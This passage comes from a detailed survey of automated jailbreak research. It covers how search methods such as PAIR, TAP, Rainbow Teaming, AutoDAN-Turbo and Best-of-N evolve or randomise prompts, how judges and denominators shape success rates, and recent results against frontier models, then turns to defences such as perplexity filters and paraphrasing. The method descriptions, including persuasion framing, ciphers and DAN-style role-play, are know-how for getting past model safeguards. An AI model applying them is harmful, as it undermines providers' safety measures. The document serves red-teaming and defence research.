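After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama 3 8B, and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures aren't comparable with most other success rates, because the search can choose an easy request within each category. Samvelyan and colleagues also had the search write ten prompts for each of 100 specific requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. It produced a jailbreak for only 7 of the requests according to JailbreakBench's own grading model, and for 41 according to Llama Guard, Meta's guard classifier. A version of PAIR that used the same model to write its prompts succeeded on 1 and 11 requests by the same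 two measures.

Reusing old prompts helped the search. It was less successful when it ignored the archive and wrote every prompt from scratch, and also when it mutated prompts only within their own cell. A prompt that works for one kind of harm seems to be a useful starting point for another.

### What if the mutator can read the replies?

The language models in AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Rainbow Teaming rewrite prompts without information about why they failed. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which gives an attacking model its earlier prompts, the target's replies and a judge's scores. The attacking model writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new prompt. If the target must never reveal a novel's murderer, for example, the assessment might identify the word "murderer" as the reason for a refusal,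 and the new prompt might ask about the last chapter's arrest instead.

PAIR runs 30 separate conversations of up to three attempts each, so it sends at most 90 queries per request. On JailbreakBench's 100 requests, it jailbroke Vicuna-13B on 88%, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama 2 on 4% and Claude 2 on none. An attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost three cents.

The attacking model doesn't have to be the most capable one available. Mixtral, an open model, succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, while GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training lowered its success rate.

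TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), from *Tree of Attacks* by Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), adds selection to PAIR. The attacking model writes four variations of each prompt it has kept, and an evaluating model removes any whose request has changed. The program sends the rest to the target, keeps the ten prompts whose replies score highest, and branches again, for up to ten rounds. The branching works like mutation and the pruning like selection, though there is no crossover.

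Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests:

| Target | PAIR: success | PAIR: average queries | TAP: success | TAP: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

GPT-4 both guided these searches and judged whether they succeeded, which could inflate the success rates, although the researchers got similar results when they graded replies by hand. Removing branching cut TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing the check for off-topic prompts instead cut it to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries.

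### From evolving prompts to evolving strategies

PAIR and TAP start afresh for every request, so they can't use what they learned from earlier ones. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a library of strategies. It compares pairs of past attempts, and when one scored higher, a language model describes what the better prompt did differently and adds that strategy to the library. For example, if quoting a librarian got the target model closer to naming the murderer in a novel than asking directly did, the new entry might be "cite a book expert".

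The program files each strategy under the reply that the weaker prompt received. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program looks up the strategies that helped before and picks those that raised the score most. If the library holds only strategies that didn't help, the program tells the attacking model to avoid them and invent something else. The method succeeded 88.5% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, and 93.4% after the researchers added seven strategies from published papers.

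The attacking model itself can also retain experience if it is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for prompts that work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) generates a varied set of goals, each with criteria for success, then turns the criteria into rewards. In one harmless example, the attacker must write text that gets an AI to encourage daily exercise. Training on many different goals makes the attacker less likely to settle on a single trick.

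*DiveR-CT* (2024) also favours reinforcement learning, partly because archive search had needed human-written prompts to start from. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because Samvelyan and colleagues started from model-generated prompts in their main experiments.

Several systems from 2026 evolve larger parts of an attack:

- EvoJail, from *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026), evolves ciphers. Each candidate is a pair of procedures, one for encoding the request and one for decoding it, and a language model mutates, combines and repairs them. The search scores both attack success and the quality of the output. It keeps every candidate that no other candidate beats on both, so the attacker gets a range of trade-offs.
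- *DARWIN* (2026) evolves strategies for getting prompts past guard classifiers. It collects new strategies from outside sources, crosses and mutates them, and revises those that fail in light of the reason for the rejection. An attack counts as successful if the classifier passes a prompt that still has its harmful intent, so success doesn't show that the model behind the classifier would answer.
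- *RedDarwin* (2026) turns 47 published jailbreak methods into skills that an AI agent can run. The agent then improves single skills, combines several or looks for new ones. One reason for working with whole methods is that an attack's search procedure may still be useful after a developer has blocked its prompts.

*Claudini* applied a similar approach to suffix attacks, using agents to rewrite the optimiser's code. All of these systems still build mostly on attacks that people invented.

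### How much does selection add to random guessing?

Best-of-N is a useful baseline because it has no selection. It makes random changes to a request, such as shuffling letters, switching capitals and altering characters, until one version gets a harmful answer. "Name the capital of France" might become "nAme the cpaital oF Frbnce". Each try starts from the original request, so the results of earlier tries don't affect later ones.

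In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 HarmBench requests. They got harmful answers to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o and 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and checked by hand every reply that the grading model had flagged. Asking Sonnet once, with no alterations, worked for 0.6% of requests. With 500 tries on Gemini 1.5 Pro, altering the requests succeeded 24% of the time, 3.5 times as often as repeating them unchanged. The method also worked on requests in images and in speech.

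With 100 tries, Best-of-N succeeded on about half of the requests to GPT-4o, whereas TAP succeeded on 94% of its own set of requests with an average of 16 queries. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because the requests and judges differed and TAP's attacking model writes far better prompts than random typing errors produce.

Tests that change only the selection rule are more informative. When Yu and colleagues picked templates at random in GPTFuzzer, the best one worked on 37% of requests, compared with 60% under their own rule. Some selection remained even in the random version, because the pool kept only templates that had worked at least once. By contrast, most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and longer conversations added less and less. Selection helps, but starting with good prompts and having a capable model rewrite them seem to matter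 at least as much. Best-of-N also benefits from a better starting prompt. When Hughes and colleagues combined it with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

Best-of-N also lets researchers estimate what a more determined attacker could do. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate after N tries roughly followed

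−log(ASR) = a N^(−b).

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate (ASR) was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000, which gives an exponent b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR), so 100,000 tries would succeed on about 88% of requests. Predictions of the 10,000-try result from the first 1,000 tries were off by 4.4 percentage points on average for text.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the success rate follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that the rate rises faster at very large N, but the paper argues that small sets of requests could cause this. Averaging over easy and hard requests can produce a curve like this on its own, so extending it far beyond the data is risky.

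### What can go wrong in the search?

A prompt can succeed by luck, so scores from a single try are noisy. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked only about 20% of the time. If a search tries 100 prompts once each, and each has a 5% chance of success, about five will succeed even though they are no better than the other 95. Scoring each prompt on many requests, as GPTFuzzer does, reduces this noise but takes more queries.

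The judge makes errors too. Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with human experts on 100 replies. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47%. They chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount jailbreaks. Plain refusals must set off far fewer false alarms than borderline replies, because PAIR scored 0% on Claude 2. If every reply had an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, 90 tries would almost always produce at least one.

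An evolutionary search exploits the judge's mistakes as readily as the target's. Samvelyan and colleagues tried using Llama Guard's score to decide which prompts stayed in the archive. The success rate was higher than usual according to Llama Guard but lower according to GPT-4, and the prompts looked worse. Many scores also quickly reached the maximum, so the search could no longer rank those prompts. Comparing pairs of replies avoids this limit, but the judge can still be wrong. In a test on cyberattacks, an automatic judge marked every prompt in the archive as successful, while human experts accepted 80–94%.

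Evolutionary search can lose diversity when one family of prompts does well early on and its descendants fill the whole population. Without the filter that removes similar prompts, Rainbow Teaming's success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but its prompts became much more alike because the search copied the same effective wording into many cells. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *DiveR-CT* found that rewarding an attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones can work at first but loses its effect as training continues. PAIR's attacking model also began to repeat itself in conversations of more than 50 attempts.

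The search can drift towards harmless requests because a model complies with them most easily. Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of asking how to cut down a stop sign. Asking how a criminal would do it is still the same request, but asking how to make a stop sign is not. If the score rewards any cooperative reply, the search favours the harmless version. Off-topic prompts can fill all ten of TAP's places and leave no room for useful ones. Mehrotra and colleagues think this is why TAP succeeded less often without its off-topic check. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes another remedy, Semantic Mirror Jailbreak, which scores each prompt on its similarity in meaning to the original request as well as on its success.

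A provider can easily notice thousands of harmful requests from one account, and Yu and colleagues warn that it may block the attacker. An attacker can avoid this by running the search on an open model and sending only the finished prompts to the closed one. Prompts that AutoDAN evolved on Llama 2 got past GPT-3.5's refusals 65.8% of the time, compared with 16.5% for GCG suffixes. How well prompts transfer also depends on the target model. Of 45 prompts that TAP found on GPT-4, 31 also worked on GPT-4o but only 5 on Claude 3 Opus.

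### Why do developers run the same searches?

A developer can send unlimited queries to its own model without being blocked, and it benefits from every weakness it finds before an attacker does. Testing with a fixed list of known jailbreaks isn't enough. Yu and colleagues found a template that worked on an older version of ChatGPT but not on the updated version, then made it work again by adding text at the beginning. They also ran GPTFuzzer on Llama 2, starting only from templates that had never worked on that model. GPTFuzzer still got the model to comply with 21 of the 46 requests it had refused with every handwritten template.

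Archive search is more useful to developers than to attackers. Developers learn which combinations of harm and style a model handles badly, while an attacker who wants one particular answer has little use for 99 other prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues, many of whom worked at Meta, give this as a reason for publishing their method.

The prompts can also serve as training data. The researchers ran 15 searches on Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the model on the prompts from 12 of them, paired with refusals. The success rate of the prompts from the other three searches fell from 92% to 0.3%, and scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the final archive worked. They expect further rounds of searching and retraining to lower this figure.

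## Which families still work against the models of 2026, and how is success counted?

Static attacks, such as ciphers and ready-made role-play prompts, now rarely work on the best-defended closed models, but adaptive attacks still work. In one large test of three recent Claude models, a program that kept rewriting its prompts got harmful answers to between 5% and 9% of requests. Some other developers' models are much easier to jailbreak. Depending on how researchers count success, the same replies can give a rate near 100% or near zero.

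### How does a judge decide that a jailbreak worked?

The simplest judge is a keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. The average attack success rate was 68.3% under a keyword check, 20.0% under a classifier trained on human preferences and 26.8% under a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The keyword check was least accurate on requests translated into rare languages. The researchers reviewed 50 replies from Vicuna-7B, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

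StrongREJECT, a scoring method from 2024, has the judge decide whether the reply is a refusal (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0), how specific it is (s, from 1 to 5) and how convincing it is (c, from 1 to 5). The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8.

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is as vague and unconvincing as possible. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success, so they would count this reply but not one rated 3 for both, which scores exactly 0.5.

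Model judges also give conflicting results. DeepInception, an attack that nests the request in layers of science fiction, never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the StrongREJECT judge. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't determine which was right.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with human labels in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The judge counts a reply as a jailbreak only if the reply complies, stays on topic and contains at least half of a list of expected harmful details. On 600 replies that the team labelled by hand, the judge missed 23.6% of jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the replies that weren't jailbreaks.

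A reply can also refuse and comply at once. If someone asks who the murderer in a novel is, a model might write, "I can't reveal that. Readers who want to avoid spoilers should skip the chapter where the doctor confesses." A keyword check would count this as a refusal, and so might a StrongREJECT judge that set r to 1 because of the first sentence.

For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) read a sample of replies that five judge models had unanimously marked as harmful. Roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a disclaimer or an educational framing. One reply described the request as emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as warning signs. Franco counts such replies as jailbreaks, which seems right when they contain everything the attacker asked for. It is less clearly right for a list of warning signs, since advice for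 victims of manipulation contains much the same list.

### Is a jailbroken answer any good?

A specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. Researchers call the loss of answer quality under a jailbreak the "jailbreak tax". If a model normally solves 80% of a set of problems but only 60% under a certain jailbreak, the jailbreak has reduced its accuracy by a quarter. Models also scored worse on a general knowledge test when they had to use the invented codes of Huang and colleagues.

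As Timm and colleagues recount, Nikolić and colleagues showed in 2025 that jailbreaks can reduce a model's abilities, but Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that the loss disappears as models become more capable. Defenders therefore can't rely on jailbreaks to make a more capable model's advice worse. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the harmful answers in their own test were accurate, and Franco warns that judges can credit fluent replies that are useless in practice. Both sets of results therefore measure a model's willingness to help better than the quality of that help.

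### What does the denominator count?

Changing the number of tries per request can reverse which of two attacks ranks higher. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues first allowed DeepInception one reply per request, while an attack that rewords the request got five searches of up to five rounds each. The rewording attack had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. When they gave DeepInception five replies and cut the rewording attack to one search, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. Cutting the searches also reduced the number of starting points, so the number of tries explains only part of the reversal.

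An ASR also needs a baseline. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, averaged over all models and attacks. But the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to the plain requests. The small model Ministral-8B showed the same pattern, apparently because the attacks confused it, but confusion seems less likely in these more capable models. Perhaps the attacks made the requests look more suspicious, though the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

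### Which attacks still work on recent Claude models?

Franco tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, which ranged from insults to malware and child exploitation. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks and had only black-box access to the targets. Franco used four kinds of attack:

- TAP, the tree search that branches from its most promising prompts.
- PAIR, which keeps revising a prompt in response to refusals.
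- Persuasion, using the techniques of Zeng and colleagues in a single prompt with no feedback.
- Six static disguises, including Base64, letter ciphers, DAN-style role-play and presenting the request as an encyclopaedia article.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated revision (PAIR) | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
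| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The PAIR row is the least reliable because its tests covered only 27 of 55 kinds of harm for Fable 5 and 38 for Opus 4.8.

The rows also differ in what counts as an attempt. A whole tree search is one attempt, however many prompts it sends, while each of the six static disguises is a separate attempt. If every successful disguise was on a different request, the disguises worked on 1.0% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of those to Fable 5, still far below the rates for tree search.

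When tree search succeeded, it usually did so early. For both Fable models, more than half of its successes came in the first of up to three rounds, so a modest rewording was often enough.

A single persuasive prompt worked about eighteen times as often on Fable 5.1 as on its predecessor, Fable 5, and did nearly as well as a full tree search. An ordinary user could exploit this result more easily than the others, because persuasion needs neither a program nor repeated tries.

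The three models also had different weak spots. With tree search and persuasion combined, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 26.7% of requests about phishing and ransomware, while both Fable models were at or near zero. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation, the highest rate in the study. Fable 5 was the worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%, despite having the lowest rate overall. The success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell with each model, from 18.6% for Opus 4.8 to 10.2% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for Fable 5.1.

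### What if only answered prompts count?

The models often returned empty replies, Fable 5 most often. An empty reply can never count as harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates for only the prompts that each model answered.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered prompts only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
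| One-shot persuasion, answered prompts only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The order of the models stays the same, but Fable 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 almost disappears under tree search. Most of that lead came from Fable 5 replying less often. The gaps between models remain under persuasion. Franco concludes that these models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasive framing, and much less in how well they resist a search.

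The first table better shows how often an attack works, because an empty reply is a failure for the attacker, whatever caused it. The second is more useful to a developer who wants to make a model less evasive and needs to know what might happen when it answers more. Even then, the comparison between models isn't quite fair. If Fable 5 didn't answer the most obvious attacks, the prompts it answered were probably subtler than those the other models answered.

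### How firm are these rates?

A reply counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different developer, labelled it harmful. Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the others, confirming 20% of the replies that reached the panel while the other four confirmed 58–67%. When it did not label a reply harmful, the reply counted only if all four of the others did. With tree search and persuasion combined, the four-vote rule gives rates of 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Requiring only one vote would raise these to 10.4%, 4.5% and 9.9%, and requiring all five would lower them to 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest under the one-vote rule, and Fable 5.1 has the highest under the other two.

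A bigger problem is that Franco attacked Fable 5.1 some months after the others, using a newer attacking model, so part of Fable 5.1's apparent weakness may come from better attacks. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of tree search and persuasion by similar amounts, and shouldn't have made the child-safety results improve. The first point may not hold, because persuasion gets only one prompt, and the quality of the writing may matter more there than in a tree search, which can recover from a poor start. Franco is more confident about the direction of the change than its size, and notes that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model would settle the question.

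The panel reviewed only replies that a quicker judge had already flagged, so it couldn't catch jailbreaks the quicker judge had missed, and the rates are, if anything, too low. But Franco didn't recreate the system prompts, output filters and monitoring of a finished product, which would make real attacks harder.

Tests of other developers' models show a similar gap between adaptive and static attacks. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models for robustness, with 100 as the best score:

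| Model | Against PAIR | Against ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 96.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 38.0 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.0 | 96.2 |

All five models resisted the ciphers well, but only Qwen3.5 and Claude 4.5 also resisted PAIR. Qwen3.5's score shows that an open-weight model can reliably refuse adaptive prompts, although anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away.

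These scores cover known static attacks, and new ones may do better. In November 2026, *For Research Purpose Only* reported a static attack that outperformed existing jailbreaks on closed models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How much does a universal jailbreak cost?

Someone who wants to build a weapon needs answers to many related questions, so a method that works on nearly all of them is far more useful than a single lucky success. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding such a method for the flagship models of four developers in July 2026.

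They broke existing jailbreaks into 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as a gap to fill in a fictitious technical manual. Another 21 add elements such as a persona or a false claim of authority, and 17 transform the content, for example by encoding it. The remaining 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, from which the team drew 1,000 at random. An experienced jailbreaker on the team built another 500 combinations by hand.

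The team tested every combination in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. In each field, a combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The team tried those that passed both tests on a full set of 72 requests, and counted any that succeeded on at least 75% as universal jailbreaks for that field.

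| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, it cost only $24 to find a universal jailbreak that gets Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks. The price hardly matters to an expert, because more than three-quarters of the hand-made combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field.

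The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, not the price of a known jailbreak. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of all combinations would. An attacker drawing at random would then expect to test at least 333 before finding one that works, and might never find one. This limit applies only to random searches through these building blocks, and the dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

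The judge's errors affect this count more than they affect an ordinary ASR. If the judge missed 23.6% of each jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. In biology, where it missed 33%, even a perfect jailbreak would fall short. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the team found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an older model. Still, the true counts are probably higher than those in the table. Timm and colleagues say the judge's error rates were similar enough across models for the comparison to hold.

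### Can both results be right?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 either. Yet Franco got 1,315 harmful replies from the same model.

Much of the difference in results comes from how each study counts success. Franco counts each request separately, and tree search can write a new prompt for each one. Timm and colleagues count an attack only if one fixed method works on at least three-quarters of the requests in a field. Franco's highest success rate, 45.6% on psychological manipulation, would fall well short of that threshold.

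The attacks also differed. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts its prompts to the target's replies, including PAIR and TAP, because running them across so many combinations and requests would cost too much. They acknowledge these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros they report for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore agree with Franco's near-zero results for static attacks.

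The results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that static attacks still work against some models. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to more than a year of work on layered defences, but an attacker who fails against those models can try another company's. Franco also tested the static disguises only one at a time, and a combination of techniques can get past a model that would resist each of them alone.

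### How long do experts need, and do conversations help?

The UK AI Security Institute measures a model's robustness by how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, Davies (2025) calls this measure rough and uses it to compare two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second. But they broke the first with a public attack they already knew, so the comparison partly reflects whether an old method still worked.

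Jailbreaking one system took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects, which Davies attributes to developers' targeted work on a narrow set of dangers. Across providers, jailbreaking the latest models took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. In a public jailbreaking competition, more capable models were only slightly more robust, and capability explained about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies concludes that robustness improved mainly because developers deliberately invested in it, not because models became smarter.

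By December 2025, the Institute had broken every model it tried. Six months later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the Institute, the US government and other testers had together spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. This suggests a large improvement, though the total hours spent by many teams aren't directly comparable with the time one team needed to succeed.

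Human attackers can also hold a conversation with the model, but the FAR.AI test used only fixed follow-up messages. In Cisco's test of 15 closed models, Conley and Chang found that Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.2% of single prompts but 11.2% of attacks in conversation. Success depended much more on the choice of model than on the choice of conversational strategy. The five strategies they compared had average success rates from 20.0% for Crescendo, which escalates gradually, to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

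Conley and Chang tested the models without product filters and didn't re-check which attacks had succeeded. They also counted each attack within a conversation separately, and conversations averaged almost five attacks, so the chance that a conversation produces at least one harmful answer may be higher than their figures.

### Which families and models lack good tests?

Suffixes and backdoors are hardly tested on closed models. Franco included neither, and FAR.AI excluded GCG along with other methods that search against a live model. Outsiders can test suffixes on closed models only by transferring them from other models. The strings that Hofer and colleagues transferred to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely worked, but they were for prompt injection against agents. A low success rate for transferred strings also doesn't show how well the same models would resist suffixes if their weights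 leaked.

Backdoors are even harder for outsiders to study, because a tester would need to influence the model's training. The developers could run such experiments themselves, but until they publish results, the lack of success rates for the leading closed models is no evidence that those models are safe from backdoors.

The tests also lag behind releases. The newest Claude model in Franco's study is Fable 5.1, and FAR.AI's results date from July 2026, so neither covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These models may be less robust than their predecessors, as Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5 in Franco's test. Scores from the security company F5 weakly support the same pattern. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave Fable 5 a security score of 98.01 in August and Fable 5.1 a score of 92.30 in another edition, though the two editions may not be comparable.

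### How serious is a given jailbreak?

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. In June 2026, a dispute about this took Claude Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. Most of the public details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how people saw the dispute.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, offered to a small group of trusted organisations. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* gives the same dates and attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak.

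The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In its statement that day, Anthropic said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the restrictions, added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The first statement had left this out. Anthropic said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It nevertheless trained the new classifier that blocks the technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

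Anthropic's defence depends on distinguishing three kinds of jailbreak. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them. Anthropic considers the Amazon technique minor.

To make such judgements less dependent on the company involved, Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale in July, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

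- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scale is meant to be exponential, with each level several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that technique would probably have scored at or near zero.

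It is reasonable to ask what an attacker gains, but the answer depends on which examples the assessors have seen. A report may use only simple vulnerabilities to demonstrate a technique that would also find difficult ones. The government may have worried about this, though Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details. Assessors would need to try the technique on harder tasks before concluding that an attacker gains nothing from it.

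The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have rated as serious, but one that does so today gains the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects it. Lowering the score makes sense when defenders already know about the flaw. It is less reassuring when the baseline changes because another company has released a capable model with weak safeguards, since the same jailbreak would then score lower even though attackers had more ways to do harm.

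## Which defence stops which family?

Some defences filter or rewrite the prompt, some give the model extra instructions or training, and others check the model's internal state or output. Most rely on a particular feature of an attack, such as odd-looking text, so a defence that stops one family can be useless against another.

### How do researchers score a defence?

If a is an attack's ASR without the defence and d is its ASR with the defence, the defence success rate is

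(a − d) / a.

If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 20%, it scores 75%, because it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that used to work. A cut from 4% to 1% also scores 75%, although the attack was already failing 96% of the time. The formula doesn't count harmless requests that the defence blocks, so a filter that rejected everything would score 100%. A score therefore means little without the number of false refusals and the amount of computation the defence uses.

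### Perplexity filters

GCG suffixes usually look like gibberish, which a perplexity filter can detect. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the earlier ones. If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. If every token has a probability of 0.0001, it is 10,000. The filter rejects prompts above a chosen threshold.

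A long, fluent prompt can hide a short suffix from a filter that scores the perplexity of the whole prompt. If 80 fluent tokens precede a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 10,000, the overall perplexity can be only about 23. A windowed filter avoids this problem by scoring short stretches separately, so the suffix would still score 10,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the plain and windowed filters against GCG on five small chat models. They set the threshold just high enough to let through every request in a standard harmful set when it had no suffix, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. Each filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts on every model. But the plain filter also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the windowed one flagged 9%. The researchers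 call rejecting that many untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

A perplexity filter also stops only a narrow range of attacks. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, put a plain perplexity filter in front of Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5 and ran five attacks. The filter cut the success rate of DSN, a relative of GCG, from 93% to 1% on Vicuna and from 94% to 2% on GPT-3.5, but the other four attacks worked as well as before. One of them, LLM-Adaptive, also uses an optimised suffix, but combines it with a long handwritten template, which probably keeps the average perplexity low.

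### Rewriting the prompt

A suffix depends on an exact string of tokens, so a defender can also disturb the string and let the model answer what remains. Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the target model read it:

| Target | GCG | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

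On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. The formula gives only 66% for Guanaco because that model answered nearly a third of the requests without any attack. Alpaca refused almost nothing even without an attack. Its attack success rate fell slightly with paraphrasing because ChatGPT, which has safety training, declined to paraphrase some of the harmful prompts.

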